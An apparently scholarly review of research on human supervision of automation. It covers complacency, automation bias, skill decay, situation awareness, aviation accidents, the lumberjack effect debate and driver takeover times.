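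If harm is complete within seconds, looking occasionally is hardly better than not looking at all. Suppose a car's automation fails once in 10,000 minutes, and the driver then has five seconds to prevent a crash. A driver who glances up once a minute would prevent only one crash in 12. As with the gauges, the sensible options are to watch almost constantly or hardly at all. Constant watching would take about 167 hours for each failure, so it is worthwhile if a crash is worse than 167 hours of watching the road, as a serious crash clearly is. By the model's own standard, then, this driver should keep watching even after weeks without a failure, although looking away will feel more reasonable with every uneventful trip.

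### Complacency and automation bias as one problem

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, connected complacency with automation bias, which means acting on a machine's advice instead of checking other evidence. It can cause omission errors, in which a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice. In their account, the two overlap because attention is central to both complacency and automation bias. People with several tasks shift their attention away from the one the machine is handling, and people with an automated adviser give less attention to information that might contradict it.

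They report complacency in experts as well as novices, and conclude that simple practice does not overcome it. They also report automation bias in experts and novices, in individuals and in teams, and conclude that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. If they are right, an organisation can't rely on experienced staff or a second reviewer to remove the problem.

But a theory of where people direct their attention does not show that they direct it badly. A pilot who turns from a reliable display to answer a radio call gives the display less attention, whether out of carelessness or good judgement. Parasuraman and Manzey's account therefore still needs the standard that Moray and Inagaki asked for. Aerossurance asks more bluntly whether complacency is just a label that impatient investigators find convenient. In 2013 Hancock complained that psychologists studying vigilance record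 a sensible adaptation as a defect, and his complaint applies here too.

The finding about practice is also ambiguous. If people look away because it is usually worthwhile, practice with a machine that seldom fails should teach them to look away more, and experts should do it too. Complacency among experts could therefore reflect either a stubborn bias or a sensible choice. Commission errors, in which people act on a machine's wrong advice, are harder to defend as sensible when the contrary evidence is already on the screen and takes only a moment to read.

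For a better test, researchers could tell people how often the machine fails, vary the payment for each failure they catch, and record where they look. People who are weighing effort against reward should look more often when the payment rises, while people whose attention is beyond their control should change their behaviour little. Telling people to be careful doesn't make checking any easier or a missed failure any more serious for them, so the reported failure of training and instructions to prevent automation bias is weaker evidence for a problem of attention than it seems.

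## The view that a person who stops doing the task loses the picture and the skill

On this view, people learn what they need to know about a task by doing it. If a machine does the work, the supervisor becomes less able to step in, however carefully they watch. They may be looking straight at the display when the machine fails and still not know what to do.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) argues in *Ironies of Automation* that a designer who thinks operators are slow and unreliable will automate as much of a plant as possible. The operators are left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, rather than a set of tasks chosen to make a sensible job. They have to check that the automatic system is working and, if it isn't, take over or call someone more experienced.

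Taking over requires practised skill. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its target, while beginners overshoot and have to correct. Bainbridge argues that these skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when. An expert who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". They have to wait to see what each adjustment does, and if the reading swings the wrong way, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they adjusted it badly. They also have more work to do, because each bad adjustment needs another to counteract it.

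People who have lost the picture and the skill usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong. The process may then need actions that aren't used in normal running, so the operator should be more skilled and less busy than average.

The operator also has to work out what is wrong, which takes knowledge of how the plant behaves. Bainbridge thinks people acquire that knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, and that they recall it easily only if they use it often. She compares unused knowledge to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and has not thought about since. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of supervisors would not have the same skills.

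Finally, the operator needs to know the current state of the process, which Bainbridge calls "working storage". This knowledge consists mostly of conclusions the operator has drawn from the readings, such as what the process will do next and what it will soon need. These conclusions take time to build up. She notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over quickly from a machine doesn't have that time to prepare.

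Calling in a more experienced person doesn't solve the problem, because that person may be out of practice too. Bainbridge also considers monitoring close to impossible. She cites Mackworth's clock test as evidence that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour, but this overstates the modest decline he found. She also argues that a person can't check a computer's decisions as it makes them if the company installed it because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

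She concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene.

Bainbridge offers little evidence that skills decay. The studies she cites on adjusting a process compare experienced operators with inexperienced ones, not with experts who have stopped practising. The research she cites on computer assistance is mixed. Ephrath reported in 1980 that operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions anyway and then had the extra work of checking the computer. This is the most direct evidence in her paper that supervising a task can be harder than doing it. But Ephrath and Young found that although people did better with manual control of a single process, they did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator.

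Her argument combines two losses that happen at very different speeds. A pilot can lose track of a flight within minutes, even after flying by hand the day before. Skill fades much more slowly. A pilot who returns from a year's leave and flies a whole trip by hand will know where the aircraft is, but may land it badly. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can test only whether people lose track of the situation, not whether they lose skill.

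### Losing track of the situation

Situation awareness is knowing what is happening in a task, what it means and what is likely to come next. Mica Endsley, an engineer who developed the idea, calls these three levels perception, comprehension and projection. A driver perceives brake lights ahead, comprehends that the lane is stopping, and projects that the lorry alongside will soon pull in. Researchers can measure awareness by freezing a simulation without warning and asking people about all three levels.

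Low awareness is a leading explanation for the out-of-the-loop problem, in which a person who takes over from a machine performs more slowly or poorly than someone who was doing the task all along. In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this explanation with a navigation task. Some people made the decisions alone, while others worked with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. Their control ranged from full, with the system only advising, to none. When the system failed, people who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked without the system. Slower decisions went with lower situation awareness, and people lost less awareness when they had kept more control.

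People under full automation knew the basic facts about as well as people in the manual condition, but they had a poorer grasp of what those facts meant. If supervisors simply looked at a reliable machine less, they should have missed the facts as well. The result is some of the best evidence that people can watch a machine work and still fail to follow what is going on. However, it concerns the speed of decisions, and a few extra seconds may not matter in a task that can wait.

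*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) shows how much people can also gain from automation. Thirty students selected and eliminated coloured boxes moving towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They were rewarded for eliminating boxes and penalised for those that reached the centre. They couldn't eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy. The experiment compared ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. In some of the ten-minute trials, the computer stopped three times at random and left the student to do everything by hand for a minute.

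More boxes reached the centre in the manual condition than at any other level of automation. Students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy and targets themselves and the computer helped carry out their choices. They dealt with fewer when it also helped devise the strategy.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), which also had 30 participants, found that people recovered less well from a failure if the automation had been carrying out decisions for them. This kind of help is the most useful in normal running, but it may leave people least prepared to work without it.

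A larger project at Idaho National Laboratory found a similar trade-off. Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, built a simulated chemical plant that novices could learn to run. They compared four arrangements:

- Manual: the person did everything.
- Intermediate: the computer proposed actions, the person chose one, and the computer carried it out.
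- Adaptable: the person could hand any of four main tasks to the computer or take them back.
- Automatic: the computer did everything, and the person watched and took over if necessary.

The researchers introduced faults and recorded how long the plant spent outside its permitted limits. The automatic plant did better than the manual one in normal running but worse after a fault, and people in the automatic condition also had poorer situation awareness. The intermediate arrangement coped with faults about as well as manual control. The adaptable arrangement came closer to the automatic plant in normal running, but did not improve awareness or the response to faults.

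These results directly support the claim that people handle a fault better when they have been doing the task themselves. They don't show that a plant is better off without automation, because that depends on how often faults happen and how much damage they do. The link with awareness is less certain than the trade-off. In the project's first experiment, with 101 psychology students, awareness did not differ between the four arrangements. Le Blanc and colleagues suggest that the students had too little training to build much awareness under any arrangement, and that the constant adjustments may have overwhelmed them.

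All these experiments are also hard to interpret because, when the computer stops, people in the manual condition carry on with what they were doing, while everyone else has to change tasks. Bainbridge cites work by Ephrath and Young showing that it takes time to shift from monitoring to controlling, even when people choose the moment. A supervisor who understood the situation perfectly might still be slow at first. Researchers could separate the delay caused by switching from the delay caused by losing the picture if they gave some supervisors a full briefing just before the failure. If the briefed supervisors were as slow as the others, the switch would be causing the delay.

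### Why acting may teach more than watching

Studies of detection partly avoid this difficulty, because people only have to report that something is wrong. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) describes experiments by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected system failures better when they controlled the system by hand than when they monitored an automated one. The clock test did not include this comparison between doing a task and monitoring it.

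One likely reason is that people who act know what should happen next. Suppose an operator opens a valve and expects the level in a tank to rise by two centimetres a minute, but it rises by only one. The operator immediately has a clue that the tank is leaking or the valve is sticking. If a computer had opened the valve, a supervisor who saw the level rising might find nothing odd. To notice the problem, the supervisor would have to know how far the computer had opened the valve and work out how fast the level should rise, which is much of the thinking the operator does.

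Supervising may also make readings harder to remember. Bainbridge cites research by Craik showing that people remember information better the more they have thought about its meaning. Operators who have to decide what to do with a reading must think about what it means, but supervisors don't have to. She adds that people can even log numbers without noticing what they are.

The advantage of doing the task probably covers only the part the person is handling. Bainbridge says that manual operators notice odd behaviour in the readings they use to control the process, but may be as poor as anyone else at noticing changes in other readings. Doing the task also takes attention. In a study by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots in an aircraft emergency reported more planning when the autopilot was on, perhaps because it freed them to think. In abnormal weather they reported less, presumably because the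 autopilot was dealing with the conditions. An autopilot may therefore help a pilot understand one problem but lead the pilot to think less about another.

Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which people overseeing a system become less aware of the situation, and less likely to be able to take over when needed, as the system becomes more autonomous and reliable. Researchers disagree about how closely this loss follows the degree of automation. Even where it follows closely, people also have good reason to look away from a reliable machine, so low awareness alone doesn't show that they lost it because they stopped doing the task. The 1995 comprehension result and Wickens and Kessel's detection results are better evidence for that explanation than a general link between reliability and awareness.

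### Losing the skill over months or years

Bainbridge expected disuse to damage both manual control and the ability to think through a problem. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested these two skills separately in 16 airline pilots. The pilots flew routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, and the researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use.

The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even though they reported practising these skills infrequently. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, and made more frequent and more serious mistakes when they had to keep track of the aircraft's position without a map display, decide which navigational step came next, or recognise that an instrument had failed.

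The manual skills that Bainbridge expected to deteriorate held up fairly well, but the cognitive skills looked weaker. This makes sense if hand control, like riding a bicycle, survives years without practice, while keeping track of a flight fades as mental arithmetic does. The result also gives reason to doubt that a supervisor can hand over the routine work without losing judgement, which seems to be the skill that declined.

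But the study had no earlier scores for the pilots, and no comparison group that had continued to fly without automation. Some of the pilots may never have been good at navigating without a map. Strauch warns that automation can hide weaknesses that people had before they began to use it, and these would look just like decay when the automation was off. The results therefore show which skills are weak among airline pilots, but not how much of the weakness is due to automation.

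In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on whether doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, became worse at finding adenomas without it. Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared measurements from before and after four Polish centres introduced the AI, which marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor guides the camera and decides what to remove.

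The study compared examinations that doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. In the later period, the doctors were using AI for some patients but not others. Most of their work was therefore the same in both sets of examinations, and all the doctors were experienced.

| | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
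| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of six percentage points in unaided detection is large enough to matter to patients and unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. If the AI caused the fall, a few months of regular use can make experienced specialists worse at working alone.

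Other changes that happened when the AI arrived could have affected the results, because the study was observational and had no group of doctors who carried on without AI over the same six months. The patients may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments did not capture. The total number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may look less carefully whether or not they have used AI.

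The examinations with AI add to the doubt, because doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of them than in the unaided examinations before the AI arrived. If the AI helped at all, something else lowered detection by more than the AI raised it. That could be a loss of skill large enough to outweigh the AI's help, but the same drop would also be expected if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time for each of them. The fairest comparison is between the later examinations with and without AI, since the date of the examination determined which patients had it. They differ by about three percentage points, which is small enough to be chance, and this comparison doesn't show whether the doctors' skills had changed.

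Even if AI caused the fall, it may have changed the doctors' habits rather than reduced their skill. Three months is a short time to forget how to recognise a polyp, especially for doctors who were still doing many examinations unaided. They may have got used to waiting for the AI to mark something, and searched less actively when it was off. A habit like that might disappear within days, whereas lost skill would need retraining. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test both groups unaided on the same recorded examinations. Testing them again a few weeks later would help to distinguish a habit from a loss of skill.

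The colonoscopy study also does not test supervision directly. The doctors were still doing most of the task, and the researchers measured how well they worked without the AI, not how many of its errors they caught. The result is relevant because a supervisor who can no longer find an adenoma alone is unlikely to notice when the AI overlooks one.

### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet on a night flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. According to the final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, which help measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot and then the automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual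 protection against stalling.

The co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, in the dark, with conflicting speed readings. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither of them mentioned it. The probes were working again after about a minute, but by then the aircraft was stalling or close to it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone on board. Strauch writes that the many simultaneous alarms about speed and stalling made it harder for the pilots to diagnose the cause.

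The start of the emergency closely matches Bainbridge's description of a takeover. The automation stopped because something was already wrong, the pilots had to control an aircraft that had just become harder to fly, and they had about a minute to understand why. A pilot who had been flying by hand would at least have known what nose angle and engine power kept the aircraft level, and could have held them until the readings returned.

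The accident had several causes besides automation: ice blocked the probes, and the co-pilots did not apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed and coordinated poorly once surprised. The BEA also found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude, where an aircraft responds differently. They could not have lost a skill they had never learned, so the accident is better evidence for Bainbridge's worry about later generations than for her claim that experts become rusty.

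Before 2009, other Airbus crews had lost their airspeed readings at cruising altitude and kept control. They too had been supervising an autopilot until it disconnected, so the sudden handover alone cannot explain why this crew lost control.

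## Is the fault in automation, or in machines that do not report what they are doing?

An autopilot that disconnects at least alerts the crew to a problem, but one that keeps flying smoothly while a fault grows may give them no reason to look. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), which the Royal Society published the following year, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued that this lack of feedback causes most of the trouble people blame on automation. If he is right, supervisors need machines that keep them better informed, rather than a larger share of the task.

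### An autopilot that hid its own corrections

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747, was over the Pacific about 300 nautical miles from San Francisco when its outer right engine slowly lost power. In Norman's account, the loss of power would have swung the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it no longer could. The crew then had too little time to work out what was wrong. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control, and it was severely damaged.

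An autopilot compares what the aircraft is doing with what it should be doing, and corrects the difference. The better it does this, the less a pilot can learn from watching the aircraft. Suppose an engine is gradually losing power, and to compensate the autopilot has to turn the control wheel two more degrees every minute, up to a limit of 20 degrees (the numbers are invented). The aircraft flies level for ten minutes and then starts to roll. An alarm at the limit would give the pilot no time to prepare, while a message at six degrees would give seven minutes. If the pilot switches the autopilot off after nine minutes, 18 degrees of correction disappear at once.

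According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the accident, the crew knew that the engine had lost power and were trying to restore it, which Norman's account leaves out. They did not notice how much control the autopilot was applying to keep the wings level. The board mainly blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments. The case is therefore a good example of a hidden correction, though not of a hidden engine failure, and also an example of divided attention.

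Norman's other case of silent compensation comes from a 1987 report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. At 35,000 feet, the second officer of a three-engined airliner noticed that the fuel in one tank was falling, although all the engines were drawing from another. The captain sent him to look at the wing from the cabin. While he was away, the captain saw that the control wheel was turned to the right, and had the first officer disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft began to roll, because the loss of fuel from one side had left it about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

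Norman concedes that the information was available to the crew. The autopilot moves the same wheel the pilots use, so any of the three could have seen it turning, but it was easy to miss. When Norman took part in an informal re-run in a Boeing 727 simulator, the second officer again failed to notice the wheel, even though he had read the report of the original incident.

Norman uses "feedback" to mean information that people will notice, not just information that is somewhere in the cockpit. This definition is sensible, but it makes his claim hard to test, because whenever a crew misses something, he can say that the feedback was inadequate. To test the claim fairly, a researcher would have to decide what counts as good feedback before seeing whether it works.

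### The talkative first officer

Norman supports his argument with two thought experiments. In one, a captain hands control to an autopilot, and in the other, to a first officer who flies by hand. The captain has stopped flying in both cases, but the first officer would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the captain would start looking for the cause. If so, the captain's problem with the autopilot is that it gives no such warning, not that the captain has handed over control.

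He also describes an accident in which a crew lacked feedback even though no automation was involved. A commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod in 1979. The first officer had called out that the approach was too low, and the captain had not answered. The captain, who was also president of the airline and had just hired the first officer, rarely answered and often flew low, so the first officer did not realise that he was incapacitated, and possibly already dead. In a simulator study by United Airlines, captains pretended to become incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew members took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise the problem and correct it.

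These cases show that people can supervise other people badly too, but not that automation is harmless. Norman's imaginary first officer notices the growing correction because he is flying by hand, as Bainbridge would expect. The captain stays informed because someone else is still doing the task. Norman's argument requires a machine that can replace that person's running commentary, and he admits that nobody knew how to build one. Any competent programmer could make an autopilot report an unusually large wheel correction, but only because someone had already thought of that problem. To comment usefully on problems nobody had foreseen, the machine would need to work out what its readings implied.

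Norman wants machines to give feedback closer to the ordinary talk of a good crew, which is continuous but doesn't demand attention. More alarms would not be a substitute. He complains that each instrument typically has its own threshold and buzzer, which produces a confusing number of unreliable warnings. The crew of Air France 447 had many alarms at once and still did not understand that they were stalling.

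Norman thinks designers neglect feedback, understandably, because the automation works without it. A designer building a device to keep an aircraft level has finished the job when the aircraft stays level. The crew need feedback only because the device will one day meet a situation it can't handle.

Norman concludes that designers should make automation either less intelligent or more so, because machines of intermediate ability can take over the work but can't cope with every problem or explain themselves. He thus partly concedes that the amount of automation matters. In a later essay on supervised cars, he summarises the argument by saying that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because supervisors learn to be complacent. This is a different reason, since a driver whose car displayed everything it was doing could still learn, over hundreds of uneventful hours, to ignore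 the display.

### Automation surprise

In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied automation surprises, in which an aircraft's automation does something its pilots did not expect. A modern flight computer has many modes, and the same input can have different effects in different modes. The computer can also change mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a set altitude. Pilots told researchers that they often wondered what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next.

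Sarter and Woods put experienced airline pilots in a simulator of a Boeing 737 with such a computer. The pilots mostly had trouble because they lost track of the active mode or misunderstood how the modes worked together. These gaps were most apparent in unusual situations when time was short. All the pilots used the automation, so the experiment does not show whether they would have coped better flying by hand.

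The 2009 crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 near Amsterdam, which killed nine people, shows how a surprise can develop. When the aircraft was still at nearly 2,000 feet, a faulty altimeter indicated that it was on the ground, so the automatic throttle cut the engines to idle, as it normally does just before touchdown. The loss of power looked right at first because the aircraft was too high and needed to slow down. The cockpit display showed the name of the new mode, but the crew did not react until the aircraft was close to stalling.

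A mode label was evidently not enough, which fits Norman's view that information can be present without being effective. But the accident also fits the view that the pilots had lost track of what the plane was doing, since a pilot who sets the throttle by hand knows where it is. Commenting on Skraaning and Jamieson's 2024 article about automation failures, Sidney Dekker and Woods described the machines in such accidents as strong, silent and difficult to direct. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they enjoyed the stories in this literature but doubted that the stories led to ideas an experiment could test.

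### Four things a machine can take over

If automation itself is the problem, then the more of the task a machine does, the worse people should recover when it fails. To test this, researchers need a way to tell which of two machines does more.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed one in 2000. They divided a task into four stages, any of which a machine can take over wholly or in part:

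| Stage | What the machine does | Example in medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Selects or highlights what matters | Draws attention to an abnormal symptom |
| Analysing it | Combines information into an assessment | Suggests a diagnosis |
| Deciding | Recommends or chooses an action | Recommends a treatment |
| Acting | Carries out the action | Delivers a drug through a pump |

The machine can also have more or less control within a stage. At the deciding stage, it might offer a list of options, choose one unless the person objects, or choose without asking. In *Designing automation for human use*, also published in 2000, Parasuraman uses this model to help designers choose what to automate. He treats the effects on human performance as the main test of a good choice.

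A machine has a higher degree of automation if it takes over later stages, takes over more of them, or has more control within a stage. A machine that suggests a diagnosis and a treatment has a higher degree of automation than one that suggests only a diagnosis, but the model doesn't measure how much higher. It also can't rank a machine that makes the whole diagnosis alone against one that offers only weak advice on diagnosis and treatment.

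### More automation and worse recovery

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues used this order to combine 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They expected more automation to help while it works and hurt more when it fails, which they call the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment twice, by degree of automation and by results. They treated results as tied when the difference was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. With three untied conditions, there are three pairs to compare. Tau is 1 if the more automated condition does better in all three pairs, (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33, if it does better in two and worse in one, and −1 if it does worse in all three.

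| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau | With more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the machine worked | 16 | 0.51 | Better |
| Performance after the machine stopped | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 | Lower |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Poorer |

The improvement in normal running is the clearest result. Five of the nine experiments on recovery found worse performance with more automation, and the average effect is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence on workload and awareness is borderline. With more automation, people reported a higher workload in two experiments and had better awareness in two. Endsley and Kaber's 1999 study found both.

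The harm seemed to increase most when the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do about it. In the six experiments that compared machines on either side of this line, the average for normal running was 0.68, and the average for recovery was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose an action themselves have to think about the situation in a way that prepares them to take over. They therefore recommend that people keep some part in deciding and acting if recovery is a serious concern. They reject the usual, less specific advice to automate a moderate amount, because they found no level below which automation brought benefits without harm.

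The figure of −0.90 is less impressive than it looks. It appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, because the others did not measure how people did after the machine stopped. Dietrich Manzey, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, worked on both of those experiments. Tau also measures how consistently results get worse, not how much worse they get, so it could be −1 whether takeovers were always one second slower or always ended in a crash.

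*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system perormance* (2014) compared manual control, full automation, and a partly automated condition in which the computer found and identified a target but the pilot kept final control of the weapon. Pilots steered least accurately in the manual condition. They responded faster to a monitoring task when they kept control of the weapon than under full automation. The result fits the recommendation to leave the final decision to a person, although it concerns alertness while the automation was running, not recovery after it failed.

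The meta-analysis includes Endsley and Kiris's navigation study and Endsley and Kaber's study of recovery from failure, so it partly summarizes evidence already used to support the claim that supervisors lose track of the situation. The participants were students in all but four of the 18 experiments. Some experiments had no manual condition, so the results do not always compare supervising a task with doing it.

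The biggest gap in the evidence on Norman's argument is whether poorer displays explain the decline in recovery. A machine that decides and acts for itself often shows its user less than one that only offers information, so poorer feedback could be the cause. Onnasch and colleagues looked for signs that better displays reduced the decline and found none, but they had so few experiments to compare that they were reluctant to conclude that displays don't help. Their results are therefore evidence that more automation tends to make recovery worse, but only weak evidence about why.

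### Licensed operators in a nuclear control room

The best-known challenge to the lumberjack effect comes from a much more realistic setting. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Each crew followed operating procedures manually and with the help of a computer system at each of three degrees of automation.

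Skraaning and Jamieson later described the scenarios in more detail. For about 30 minutes, the crew tested the system that relieves excess pressure, opening and closing 16 small valves that control larger relief valves. One of the small valves failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The crew could fix this by closing another valve, called a block valve. A disturbance then made the plant use the pressure relief system again, and the crew had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a loss of coolant. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, and the stuck valve caused the same problem again.

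When the computer did more of the work, Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on how well crews handled the stuck valve and no reduction in workload. Crews' awareness rose with the degree of automation, which accounted for about 30% of the variation in awareness scores. The lumberjack effect predicts that awareness and handling of the failure would both get worse. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work. In a 2018 exchange, they had gone further, arguing that simple and complex systems differ in kind and that experimental data are a poor basis for predicting performance in complex ones.

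### Was it a proper test?

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the wrong component had failed for a test of the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automation itself breaks down or gives bad advice. The valve was part of the plant, while the crews' automation was the computer system that helped them with procedures. If that system kept working, it might well make a broken valve easier to deal with.

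This seems to me the strongest of their objections, but it doesn't dispose of the experiment.

The stuck valve left the plant in a state that the next step of the procedure did not allow, so the computer could not continue and the crew had to solve the problem themselves. But a computer that stops at the right step gives its users a useful clue. The experiment therefore tested automation that halts visibly, which Norman would expect people to handle well.

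The two sides also disagree about how awareness was measured. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers scored whether these ratings agreed with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Skraaning and Jamieson answer that pausing a realistic simulation to ask questions disturbs the work, and that the valve problem ran through the whole scenario, so operators were not just recalling an isolated event. This explains why they chose the measure, but it does not show that the ratings reflect what operators knew at the moment of the failure. The finding that awareness rose is therefore less secure than the finding that performance did not fall.

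Only eight crews worked in each condition, so the experiment could have missed a real effect on performance. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusions and added data from two more scenarios. They again found no effect of the degree of automation on response time or task performance. They estimated the statistical power of this larger analysis at 0.94, a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. The analysis could still have missed a smaller effect, but it largely answers the objection about sample size.

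Skraaning and Jamieson have a weaker answer to two other objections. The experiment did not measure performance in normal operation, so it could test only half of the predicted trade-off. The operators also said they felt more out of the loop as automation increased. Skraaning and Jamieson suggest the operators may have been unused to the new system or disliked automation. That is possible, but professionals may also notice a risk that doesn't show up in a few simulated failures.

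The studies support a lumberjack effect in laboratory tasks, mostly with students, when the automation itself stops working. They don't establish one for trained crews whose automation keeps working while the plant fails. Both findings could be true, and neither side has shown that the other's result is wrong.

### Failures that automation conceals

The argument has since moved from how much a machine does to how it fails. Skraaning and Jamieson complain that experiments mostly use a sudden, unexplained loss of an automatic function, which is easy to arrange but unlike many real accidents. They are more interested in failures that spread through connected systems, including cases where working automation conceals a broken component. One of their examples is Air Transat Flight 236, which lost its fuel through a leak over the Atlantic in 2001 and glided to the Azores. The leak closely resembles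 one that Norman described in 1989. Kanaan and Donmez, who reviewed research on automated driving for the same 2024 discussion, found only two studies that used such connected failures.

This matters for Norman's argument because a sudden loss of automation is usually obvious. Better feedback can help people understand what has happened, but it can't do much to reveal the failure. When a fault is concealed, whether anyone notices it at all may depend on the feedback. Experimenters who use only sudden losses are therefore likely to underestimate how much good displays can help.

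Randall Mumaw, who studies aviation accidents, argued in the same discussion that specialists in human performance should concentrate on how an interface shows what the automation is doing, and leave the types of failure to others. Skraaning and Jamieson think this is too narrow, because designers first need to know which failures recur. They and their colleagues have begun experiments with nuclear operators to test whether connected failures cause problems for people.

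Some direct evidence also supports Norman's remedy. Researchers call a display transparent when it shows a machine's goals, the reasons for its actions and the outcomes it predicts. Reviews by Bhaskara and colleagues in 2020 and van de Merwe and colleagues in 2024 indicate that such displays can improve awareness and the use of automation. Skraaning and Jamieson, who have tested transparency in nuclear simulators, advise tempering enthusiasm and say people often use the word vaguely. Even if transparency helps, a supervisor might still do worse than someone doing the task by hand.

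### An experiment that could settle it

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to vary the degree of automation and the quality of feedback independently. One group would work by hand. In two groups the person would decide and the machine would act, and in another two the machine would do both. One group in each pair would have an ordinary display, and the other a display that also showed how hard the machine was working and whether that was changing. The manual group would need the same information about the plant or aircraft. Otherwise, the supervisors might do better just because they had better instruments.

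With invented recovery times, the competing predictions look like this:

| | Feedback is the problem | Not doing the task is the problem | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working by hand | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Machine decides and acts, ordinary display | 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Machine decides and acts, better display | 20 seconds | 60 seconds | 40 seconds |

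To meet Wickens and colleagues' main objection, an experiment would have to make the automation itself fail. Some failures should be sudden and others hidden, because the display might matter only for the hidden ones. The researchers would also have to take measurements while the system runs normally, and ask people about the system's current state as well as which readings were important.

The hardest requirement is that each person should face only one failure. People often miss a machine's first failure but get better at catching later ones, so an experiment with repeated failures may measure how well they deal with a machine they already distrust. But one failure per person yields very little data. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 50% catch rate from a 75% one, researchers would need about 58 people in each group, or 290 for five groups, and twice as many to test both kinds of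 failure. If they tested crews, as in a nuclear control room, they would need that many crews. Norman wrote in 1989 that he planned a formal experiment on his silent autopilot and talkative first officer. It would have compared two kinds of feedback while the captain did equally little of the flying.

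## Can a driver take back control in time?

Researchers have run far more takeover experiments on driving than on cockpits or control rooms. A car keeps moving while its driver takes back control. At 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour), it covers 90 metres in three seconds. Hard braking takes roughly another 65 metres, so a driver who needs three seconds to start braking needs about 155 metres of clear road to stop.

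A driver who takes over has to look, understand and decide, and also move their hands to the wheel and feet to the pedals, sometimes while still working out what is happening. After the first action, the driver still has to bring the car under steady control. Cameras and sensors can time the driver's eye movements, hand movements and first action, but they can't show when the driver understands the scene.

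### The first reaction

Most researchers report a single number, the takeover time, measured from a request to take over, or from the start of a dangerous event, until the driver brakes or steers. Many studies stop timing when the driver turns the steering wheel two degrees or presses the brake pedal a tenth of the way down.

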